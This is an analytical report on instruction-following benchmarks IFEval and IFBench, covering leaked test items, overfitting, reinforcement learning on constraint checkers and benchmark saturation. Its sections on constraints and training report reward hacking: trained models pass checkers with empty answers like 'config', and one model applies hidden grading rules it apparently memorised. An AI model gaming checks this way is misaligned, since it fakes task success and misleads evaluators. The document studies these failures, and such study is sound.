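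A benchmark of the whole system should allow every aid that its users would have, and state which ones the system used. Some constraints then stop being informative. If constrained decoding guarantees valid JSON, the benchmark has to score the JSON's contents. If the system can run code to count words, an exact word count mainly tests whether it checks its draft and can shorten or lengthen it without making the text worse, so the benchmark also needs to measure quality.

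## Training on the checks: contamination, overfitting and transfer

Training can raise a model's score on exact constraints without improving its general skill at following them. For example, a model might pass an IFEval prompt that asks for a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words because its training data included that prompt, because it was trained on thousands of other requests for "at least N words", or because it learned to write whatever such checkers accept.

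| Route | What the model trains on | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The test's own prompts, or close variants | The model reproduces test items that are not in its input, or does worse when the items are reworded |
| Overfitting to constraint types | New prompts with the test's types of constraint | The score holds on new prompts of the same types but drops on new types of similar difficulty |
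| Tuning to the test's style | The layout of the test and the habits of its scoring | The score drops when the layout changes, or answers pass the checker while a judge finds them poor |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls the first route "benchleaking". Its term "benchmaxxing" covers the other two routes, since it means any optimization towards a benchmark without using its test items.

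### Looking for leaked test items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four open base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, for leaked benchmark items. It gave each model a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, and let the model keep writing after it had answered. An item counted as leaked only if a model wrote out both the full question and the reference answer, with neither in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, including a typo in the original. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered its average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, since it could have solved some of those items anyway.

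The 20 benchmarks did not include IFEval or IFBench, and the method would need changes to work on them because their prompts have no reference answers. A search could only find reproduced prompts. A leaked prompt is less useful than a leaked solution, because the model still has to write text that fits the constraints.

Rewording the prompts is another way to look for memorization. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original IFEval prompts and 93.3% when it also had to pass a rephrased version. Two independent attempts, each with a 95.9% chance of success, would both succeed only 92% of the time, so the rewording had almost no effect on GPT-5's performance. This is good evidence that GPT-5 doesn't depend on the exact wording, but it doesn't rule out training on paraphrases.

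Developers often remove test items from training data by searching for exact copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) point out that paraphrases survive this filter. Dong and colleagues found that training on close variants can improve results. They generated new variants of IFEval prompts, removed only exact matches with IFEval++, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on successful answers to the rest. The share of prompts on which the model passed all ten versions rose steadily and exceeded 45% after 200 training steps. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered the share.

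A third check is to change a rule and see whether the model still follows the old one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a case from Terminal-Bench, a test for agents. Kimi K3.1's output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, and the model kept applying those rules after researchers edited the task to contradict them. For IFEval, one could change "at least 400 words" to "at most 150 words" and see whether the model still writes 400.

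### Turning a checker into a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt. The reward for an answer is a sum over the prompt's *n* constraints:

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

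Here *v* is the checker's verdict on a constraint, and developers can use the multiplier *m* and the weight *w* to count some constraints more than others.

Suppose four answers to the bread prompt, which has three constraints, earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average of 2. It makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

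### What transferred in the IFBench experiments

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types, called IFTrain, which are separate from the 58 types in IFBench. They attached constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to requests from a public dataset, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The models had therefore practiced the constraint types in IFEval but not those in IFBench.

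Their main run started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. That version had already gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Test | Released Tülu 3 8B | DPO version | DPO version after RLVR on constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.4 | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 28.9 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 34.5 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
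| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The IFBench score of 44.6 comes from the paper's tables. The text gives 45.9, but the tables list that score for a different model, so the text may contain an error.

The gain on IFBench shows that some of the skill carries over to new constraint types. The gain was largest for constraints on words, where the pass rate rose from 7% to 48%, and smallest for counting, from 45% to 53%.

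Pyatkin and colleagues then varied the training data to find out what helps:

- **Constraints per prompt.** They trained with up to one, two and so on up to six constraints in a prompt. Training with up to five or six worked better than stopping at three, even though no prompt in either test has more than three.
- **Seen and unseen types.** They trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they included.
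- **Ranges of numbers.** Many constraints contain a number, such as a maximum number of sentences. Models that trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and met limits of 1 to 20 in the test did consistently worse than models that trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.
- **Left-out categories.** Leaving out the length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or format made little difference, and the model still scored about 90%.

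The last result may be weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. Before this training, the model met 94% of the format constraints but only 69% of the length constraints, so it had less room to improve on format.

The training method mattered too, but mainly for familiar constraint types. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO scored 29.3%.

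After RLVR, models that started as base models scored higher on IFBench than those that had already been trained as assistants. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% when it started as a base model and 45.9% when it started as an assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues credit reasoning, because the base models used a template that made them reason before answering. But the base-model runs also allowed much longer outputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

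Training can also fit a model to a test's layout. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on the single-turn version of IFBench after training on single-turn prompts, but only 34.7% after training on multi-turn ones. Training on a mix of the two gave 54.8%.

### Constraints at the expense of the task

The trained Tülu model lost 12 points on AlpacaEval, which uses a model judge to compare general answers. The checker's reward involves no such judge, and training on it can produce outputs that ignore the question. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the prices.

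This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent it with a second model that scores general quality. An answer that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if its quality score was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the gain from training. Much of that gain may therefore have depended on the model neglecting the task.

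*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in five setups with small models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on constraints raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint conflicts with the content. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model already met the constraints before training, so the constraints can't be the whole cause. In one case, the task was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The original model met the rule with a short, sensible explanation, but after training its entire answer was "config".

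Goldstein and colleagues found that after 180 steps of training on IFTrain, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, the median was down to 18 words.

Large models can also pass a check without answering the request. When Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to explain a topic, it did so well. When they added a rule to include exactly five numbers, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check. Among the leading models they tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers. This pattern is consistent with developers tuning models to the test's style, but they don't disclose enough about their training to confirm it.

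Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate how likely an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. "Config" would be a very unlikely explanation of a function. Rewarding likelihood directly made a small Qwen3 model's answers worse and lengthened them from 485 to 1,677 tokens, because repetitive text is easy to predict. CALIF therefore gives a small bonus only within a range, from the likelihood of the original model's answer to the full prompt up to the likelihood of its answer to the request alone. With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.6 and the average IFBench score rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as with ordinary RLVR.

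Training on constraints can also make other skills harder to train later. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models on IFTrain and then gave them competition mathematics problems. The models increasingly answered immediately instead of working through the problem, and they solved fewer problems than before the IFTrain training, even with 32 attempts at each. Later training in mathematics had fewer successes to reinforce. Each result comes from a single training run.

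### Overfitting or a harder test

Most models score far higher on IFEval than on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to IFEval's constraint types, because the two tests use the same kind of task and the same scoring, but IFBench's constraints are unfamiliar. IFBench's constraints could also be harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging ones, so a gap would appear even if no model had trained on IFEval's types. The number of constraints per prompt can't explain the gap, because IFBench prompts have fewer.

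Difficulty clearly matters. Before the extra training, Tülu's DPO version met 45% of IFBench's counting constraints, 13% of its sentence constraints and 7% of its word constraints. All three types came from the new test, so novelty alone doesn't explain the wide spread.

Experiments that keep the test fixed and change only the training give better evidence of overfitting, because a difference in difficulty between IFEval and IFBench can't explain their results. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained on different ranges of numbers, the IFEval score dropped. Adding IFEval's constraint types to the training data improved the IFEval score much more than the IFBench score.

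Experiments that compare gains on the two tests are harder to interpret. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used variations of 433 IFEval prompts, with pairs of good and bad answers, to train models, then tested them on the other 108 prompts.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
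| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 |

Qwen gained 19.5 points on the familiar constraint types in IFEval and 5.5 on the new ones in IFBench, which looks like a clear case of overfitting. Llama gained 14 points on IFBench, almost twice its gain on IFEval. It had less room to improve on IFEval, but overfitting alone would not have produced its gain on IFBench.

A larger gain on IFEval than on IFBench also doesn't prove that a model was trained on IFEval's constraint types. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on mathematics, its pass rate rose by 6.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 on IFBench. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were 7.9 and 1.6 points. Neither run included training on constraints, yet both widened the gap between the tests.

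The evidence shows that practice on a constraint type helps most with that type, but it doesn't show that this explains most of the gap between commercial models' IFEval and IFBench scores. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on IFBench's constraint types and keep IFEval's out of its training. Familiarity would be the larger factor if the model then did better on IFBench, and difficulty would be the larger factor if it still did better on IFEval.

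### Later training methods

Several groups have since trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and reported both tests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on IFEval and IFTrain types (Pyatkin and colleagues) | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| RLVR on IFTrain (Goldstein and colleagues) | 71.2 → 76.4 | 27.0 → 43.0 |
| RLVR with replayed failures (*Replay Failures as Successes*) | 72.6 → 81.0 | 26.2 → 35.8 |
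| Preference pairs from IFEval prompts (Li and colleagues) | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
| RLVR on LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | 71.2 → 72.3 | 27.0 → 27.8 |

The starting scores differ because the groups tested the model under different conditions, and they trained it for different lengths of time. Still, the two largest gains on IFBench came from training on IFTrain's constraint types, which Pyatkin and colleagues designed to cover skills such as copying and counting.

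LIFT-Train is the training set that accompanies LIFT-Bench, the test with constraints on single sections. Training on it raised the model's score on LIFT-Bench from 42% to 82% but hardly changed the other two scores. Its reward includes constraints on content, and Goldstein and colleagues saw no collapse in answer length. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two broader tests that none of this training targeted, LIFT-Train raised the scores by less than a point, while IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8 points. These differences are small, but they suggest that IFTrain's 16-point gain on IFBench did not make the model better at following instructions in general.

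In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang and colleagues address a weakness in the reward. If only a perfect answer earns a reward, a weak model facing many constraints almost never gets one. Counting the constraints met gives more frequent rewards, but two answers can earn the same reward while breaking different constraints.

The method turns some failures into successes by changing the prompt. If a bread recipe meets every rule except the ban on the letter "z", the software removes the ban and treats the recipe as a perfect answer to the shorter prompt. The original attempt still counts as a failure, so training includes the same recipe both as a success without the ban and as a failure with it.

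For each prompt, the model writes six answers and the software replays two failures. Early in training, the software favors failures where the model was least certain of its next words. Later it gives more weight to failures that met the most constraints. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.6% on IFBench when training added up the constraints without replay, 33.7% when it also replayed random failures, and 35.8% when it replayed selected ones. Replay and selection each added 2.1 percentage points.

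### Keeping a test informative

Prompts generated after a model's training protect against contamination. Goldstein and colleagues released the software that generates their tasks, so anyone can make a new set. But new prompts don't reveal overfitting if they use the same constraint types as the old ones.

New constraint types can reveal overfitting, but only until developers train on them. IFBench's constraint types and checkers are public, so a developer could write thousands of training prompts for them without using any of the benchmark's 300 test prompts. A high IFBench score is therefore evidence of transfer only if the developer kept those types out of training.

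A private test set can hide both the prompts and the constraint types, though this may or may not delay saturation. Its scores can still leak information about the test. If a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps the changes that raise the score, the model gradually adapts to the hidden test. *BAITBENCH* lists this repeated querying as one way that test information reaches a model.

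The scoring should change to account for models tuned to the test's style. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score. Reporting a quality rating as well would expose poor answers like "config", though the rating would depend on a judge.

Another option is to give models instructions that conflict with their training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) did this with eight kinds of counterintuitive instruction and found that models that do well on ordinary instructions often followed the patterns they learned in training instead.

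## Scores on IFEval and IFBench from 2023 to 2026

The best scores on IFEval reached about 95% in 2025 and have stayed there. On IFBench, the best score rose from 69.3% in 2025 to 83.3% in November 2026, with nearly all of that gain coming by March 2026.

These figures come from four groups. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 for the paper that introduced IFEval. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created IFBench, and its code repository, Ai2's *IFBench*, lists 12 models' scores on both tests. Alibaba published early 2026 scores for its own models and its competitors' in a release post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, and in Qwen's model card for the 27-billion-parameter version (a page of technical details). Artificial Analysis runs IFBench on new models itself, and its *IFBench Benchmark* shows the top scores as of November 2026.

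The dates in the table are dates of publication.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Metric | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 76.9% | Prompt-level, strict | Zhou and colleagues |
| IFEval | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 79.3% | Prompt-level, loose | Zhou and colleagues |
| IFEval | July 2025 | Models as small as 2 billion parameters | Over 80% | Not stated | Pyatkin and colleagues, citing developers |
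| IFEval | 2025 | o3 | 95.0% | Not stated | Ai2 |
| IFEval | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | Not stated | Alibaba Cloud |
| IFEval | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0% | Not stated | Qwen |
| IFBench | July 2025 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below 50% | Prompt-level, loose | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| IFBench | 2025 | o3 | 69.3% | Prompt-level, loose | Ai2 |
| IFBench | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 76.5% | Not stated | Alibaba Cloud |
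| IFBench | May 2026 | Grok 4.20 (March version) | 82.9% | Prompt-level, loose, average of five runs | Artificial Analysis |
| IFBench | November 2026 | Grok 4.3 (medium) | 83.3% | Prompt-level, loose, average of five runs | Artificial Analysis |

Some IFEval scores are reported without the metric used, which makes them hard to compare. GPT-4's answers from 2023 score 76.9%, 79.3%, 83.6% or 85.4%, depending on whether one counts prompts or single constraints and whether the check is strict or loose. A model with an unlabeled IFEval score of 85 could therefore be well ahead of the original GPT-4 or no better.

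The two main sources for IFBench scores are easier to compare because both use prompt-level loose accuracy, though their setups differ slightly. Artificial Analysis' version has 294 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, while the paper's has 300. Ai2 sets the temperature, which controls the randomness in picking each token, to 0. Artificial Analysis normally uses 0.6 for reasoning models.

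### IFEval near its ceiling

GPT-4 passed about 79% of prompts under loose scoring when IFEval came out, so the test was never very hard for the best model. By 2025, o3 had raised the pass rate to 95%, if its score is also a loose one. Later models have made little or no progress. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5, and the best scores in Alibaba's tables from February 2026 are 95.0% and 94.8%. With 541 prompts, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about two points, which is too wide to distinguish these four results.

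IFEval scores also no longer vary much with model size. Qwen reports 89.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, 95.0% for the 27-billion version and 92.6% for the 397-billion version. On IFBench, the smallest scores 59.2% and the other two both score 76.5%.

### Measuring the rise on IFBench from the best model

The top IFBench score rose 14 points in the 16 months to November 2026, from the 69.3% that the repository lists for o3. The rise is more than 33 points if measured from the IFBench paper's headline result, which was that leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. However, the paper also mentions that o3 did better than the models Pyatkin and colleagues had trained themselves, the best of which scored about 54%.

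The repository's scores for the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained differ from the paper's by up to 2.8 points, so its figure for o3 could also be off by a few points. An error of that size would not change the overall result.

xAI's Grok 4.20 (version 0309, for March 9, 2026) scored 82.9%, 13.6 points above o3. In the eight months after March, the top score rose another 0.4 points, or about one question out of 294.

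Based on that model's date, scores on IFBench reached 80% within eight months of the benchmark's release. An earlier model may have reached 80%, but probably not much sooner, because the best of the six leading models in Alibaba's February table scored 76.5%. IFEval has no comparable figure because GPT-4's initial score was already so close to 80%.

### Large differences between developers

The record scores don't show how far apart strong models are. In a May post about IFBench, Ai2 (2026) published a set of scores from Artificial Analysis. The table lists them beside the two earlier sets.

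| Developer | 2025, from Ai2 | February 2026, from Alibaba Cloud | May 2026, from Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | – | – | Grok 4.20: 82.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 52.3% | Gemini 3 Pro: 70.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% |
| OpenAI | o3: 69.3% | GPT-5.2: 75.4% | GPT-5.5: 75.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 32B: 37.3% | Qwen3.5-397B: 76.5% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet: 42.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 58.0% | Three Claude models: 54.3–58.6% |

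The three Claude models in the last column are Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The lowest-scoring of them was 28.6 points behind Grok 4.20. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. It scored 57, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and three points behind GPT-5.5.

So a model's score depends much more on who made it than on its size or general ability. Anthropic's small model, Haiku, scored within about four points of Opus. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 77.2%, a tenth of a point more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

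The six models in Alibaba's February table differ much less on IFEval, where they score from 90.9% to 94.8%, than on IFBench, where they score from 58.0% to 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 scores lowest on both, but it trails the top IFEval score by only about 21 of 541 prompts.

Different groups produced the columns, so small changes between them mean little. Google's apparent gain of 25 points on IFBench since 2025 may also be overstated. Ai2's repository lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at only 65.4% on IFEval, 21 points below the small Qwen3 8B. A fault in the set-up, such as answers being cut off or badly extracted, seems more likely than a real weakness of that size, and it could have lowered the model's IFBench score too.

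OpenAI's models seem to have stopped improving on IFBench early. Qwen's model card lists a score of 75.4% for GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025. Nine months later, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% with reasoning effort set to "xhigh".

### Why the top scores stopped rising

Impossible prompts and grading errors can keep the highest achievable score on a benchmark below 100%. A ceiling of about 83% on IFBench would explain why no model has scored much higher, but not why OpenAI's models have stayed at about 75% and Anthropic's below 60%, since xAI's models have scored higher than both.

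For those developers, a lack of effort is a better explanation. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that complex instruction following overlaps little with what most labs train for. They invest heavily in coding and tool use because gains there carry over to other tasks and benchmarks, whereas instruction following rarely improves as a byproduct. He also pointed to the breadth of IFBench, which makes it hard to raise the score with a narrow training recipe. Breadth can explain slow progress in general, but not the gaps between developers, since they all face the same 58 constraint types.

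On IFBench, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 51.7%, and Qwen3.5-122B, about half the size and one generation newer, scored 76.1%. Alibaba Cloud attributes Qwen3.5's post-training gains mainly to reinforcement learning on a much larger range of tasks, and says it did not optimize for specific metrics. It doesn't say which tasks improved instruction following, so the training may or may not have included constraints like those in IFBench.

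The phrase "lack of effort" may also be unfair to Anthropic. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, leading models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. Some developers may have seen that trade-off and decided not to pursue higher scores.

Among the top scores, MiniMax-M3, from a Chinese developer, matches Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, and Grok 4.3 is only 0.4 points ahead. A ceiling would produce matching scores from different developers, but this match could easily be a coincidence.

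The release dates of IFBench's top three models are more informative, since all three were out by mid-June 2026. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new releases, and by November it was using Grok 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges for other tests, but none of these is in the top three. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have stayed at the lower scores where their predecessors levelled off, but Grok 4.7 comes from xAI, which already held the record. If Artificial Analysis did test Grok 4.7, either xAI stopped working on this skill or there was little room left to improve.

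The new record of 83.3%, which Grok 4.3 set in November at its medium reasoning setting, may not reflect any progress. The same model scored 81.3% in May, with no reasoning setting named, so the two-point difference could come from the setting or from chance.

Could wrong verdicts account for the missing 17%? That would be about 49 of the 294 questions, or roughly what ten of the 58 constraint types would cover if all types were equally common. Several types do look hard to check:

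- The response must start with a verb. "Water" and "book" can each be a verb or a noun.
- Every *n*th word must be in French. "Table" and "place" are words in both languages.
- Words with odd and even numbers of syllables must alternate. People disagree about "fire".
- The answer must list the start dates of all the battles Napoleon fought. Historians don't agree on what counts as a battle.

A model can get around the first three by choosing unambiguous words, but not Napoleon's battles if the checker compares the answer with a stored list. Most of IFBench's constraints are not of that kind, so checker error probably explains only some of the missing 17%. Pyatkin and colleagues also checked samples by hand for prompts whose request and constraint couldn't both be satisfied, which makes a large number of impossible prompts less likely.

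Results for individual questions would help settle this. Artificial Analysis runs each question five times on every model, so one could look for questions that no model has ever passed and read the rejected answers. If there are about 49 such questions and many of the rejected answers are correct, 83% is close to the ceiling. If different models fail on different questions, the ceiling is higher and models still have room to improve.

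### The removal of IFBench from the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its index on August 5, 2025, about a month after the paper came out. On May 11, 2026, in the post with the scores above, Ai2 wrote that the test had not saturated. Most tests in the index saturate within about six months, according to Jackson, but he said that progress on IFBench had been uneven and that new frontier models still did not always do well. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, but it relied here on Jackson, who helps run the index.

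Five weeks later, on June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of the index, which upgraded three tests and removed one, IFBench, "due to saturation". Artificial Analysis explained that the benchmark "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". IFBench had been released eleven months earlier and had been in the index for ten months.

The announcement contains no IFBench scores, and the published scores show no jump between May and June that would explain the change of view. MiniMax-M3 may have joined the top-scoring models in those weeks, but it did not outscore them.

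Whether the May or the June statement is right depends on the models being compared. A single score from 294 questions has a margin of error of about two to four points, depending on how consistently a model passes or fails the same question. By that standard, the IFBench scores of the two Grok models were too close to tell apart, and those of the five models from Google and OpenAI that scored between 73.9% and 78.0% were barely distinguishable. But the gap between any of these models and the Claude models was at least 15 points.

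"Saturation" is also a questionable word for a test on which the best models still fail one question in six. "Stagnation" fits better unless the real ceiling is about 83%. Artificial Analysis may also have had another motive, which it doesn't give as a reason. Version 4.1 moved the index towards tests of agents, and IFBench was a single-turn test whose rankings, as Jackson had said in May, didn't match the rest of the index.

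Ten months is an ordinary length of time for a test to stay in the index. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition added on the same day as IFBench, was removed in January 2026 after five months. A test of reasoning over long documents was added one day later and stayed for 14 months. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Bench Banking, two of the upgraded tests added in version 4.1, had been removed by September. These periods reflect more than saturation, because Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces a test with a better version.

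Removing IFBench may also have affected which company's model ranked higher. In version 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 56 points to 55. Opus 4.7 was roughly 20 points behind GPT-5.5 on IFBench. If Opus 4.8 was about as far behind, including the test at a weight of about 5% would have erased its lead. The weights in version 4.1 range from 4% to 20%.

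## How saturation is measured and what predicts it

Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its index for saturation while the best models still failed about one question in six. Whether that counts as saturation depends on the definition. Saturation could mean that models match human performance, that they approach a perfect score, or that the test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

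Human-level performance is hard to define. A person with a word processor and plenty of time could meet almost any constraint in IFEval, but the same person writing in one go would miss many of the word limits. Akhtar and colleagues point out that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and that a test may still distinguish between models after they overtake people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a similar point about optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, where a better model can still beat one that equals the human result.

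A near-perfect score is a poor criterion for saturation if the test contains bad questions, because then nobody can reach 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% for nine widely used tests. The 42% is for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. It can't be the share of wrong reference answers, because the small model Tülu 3 8B scores 88% on that test. The survey's chart labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of bad questions among the 50 that a method ranks as most suspect, so the rates for whole tests are probably much lower.

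Akhtar and colleagues start from the loss of separation between scores, which occurs in both saturation and stagnation. Detecting this loss requires knowing which differences between scores are real.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts its designers could have written. Suppose a model would pass 80% of those. On one set of 300 it might pass 78%, and on another 83%. The standard error is the typical size of this deviation. For a pass rate *p* and *n* prompts, it is

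SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 300 prompts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/300) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or 4.5 points either way. Averaging several runs on the same prompts reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from prompts that happen to be unusually easy or hard.

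The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both. When both scores are near 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 3.3 points, so the gap has to exceed about 6.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes the two models answered different prompts, but they answer the same ones, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose one model passes 246 of 300 prompts and another passes 231, a gap of five points. If the first passes 30 prompts that the second fails, and the second passes 15 that the first fails, the standard error of the gap is only 2.2 points and the gap is probably real. Comparing results prompt by prompt can therefore reveal a difference between models that their overall scores alone are too imprecise to show.

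### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues' index runs from 0 to 1 and needs only overall scores. Five IFBench scores that Ai2 listed in May 2026 can illustrate how it works: 82.9% and 81.3% for two Grok models, and 78.0%, 77.2% and 77.1% for three Gemini models. Ai2 didn't list every model, so these may not have been the five highest scores.

1. Subtract the fifth score from the first. The gap is 0.829 − 0.771 = 0.058.
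2. Replace the number of questions with its square root, the "effective size". The 294 questions in Artificial Analysis' version of IFBench count as 17.1.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap from the effective size: √((0.829 × 0.171 + 0.771 × 0.229)/17.1) = 0.136.
4. Divide the gap by the standard error. The ratio *R* is 0.058/0.136 = 0.43.
5. The index is exp(−*R*²), which comes to 0.83.

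The saturation index is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" if the index is at least 0.9, "high" if it is at least 0.7, "moderate" if at least 0.3, "low" if at least 0.01, and "very low" below that. On this scale, IFBench's saturation is "high".

With all 294 questions counted in step 2, the standard error is 0.033, *R* is 1.76 and the index is 0.04, so the same scores on the same test are now rated "low".

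Akhtar and colleagues print their calculation for five other benchmarks. In the table, the last column repeats it with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index with √*n* | Index with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
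| IFBench | 294 | 5.8 | 0.83 (high) | 0.04 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | Below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | Below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | Below 0.01 (very low) |

### How much noise to assume

The square root of the number of questions is a compromise, because the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Using the full number would make the standard errors of the largest benchmarks so small that these benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated, even if their top models differed by a trivial amount.

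A better reason to assume extra noise is that scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the output limit and the way software extracts the answer, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation. But on IFBench, taking the square root has the same effect as adding an error of about nine points to each score. When Ai2 scored the same models once for the IFBench paper and once for its code repository, the results differed by at most 2.8 points. Adding a 2.8-point error to each score would put the index at 0.28, which is still "low".

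To test how much their choices in defining the index matter, Akhtar and colleagues compared the default index with versions that use the full number of questions, an effective size of 1 for every benchmark, or the top three models instead of the top five. A rank correlation of 1 between the default and another version would mean that both put the 60 benchmarks in the same order.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep their label |
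|---|---|---|
| Top three models | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Effective size of 1 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The index ranks benchmarks from most to least saturated fairly reliably, but the labels depend mostly on the settings. Akhtar and colleagues say that most label changes are to a neighboring label. But four of the six benchmarks in the table above move by two labels or more, though these six may not be typical.

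The labels also don't match ordinary significance testing. Akhtar and colleagues consider two models statistically similar if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives an index of 0.02, well within the "low" range. With the square root, the first and fifth models are statistically similar on every benchmark in the table, even Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap is 11.4 points.

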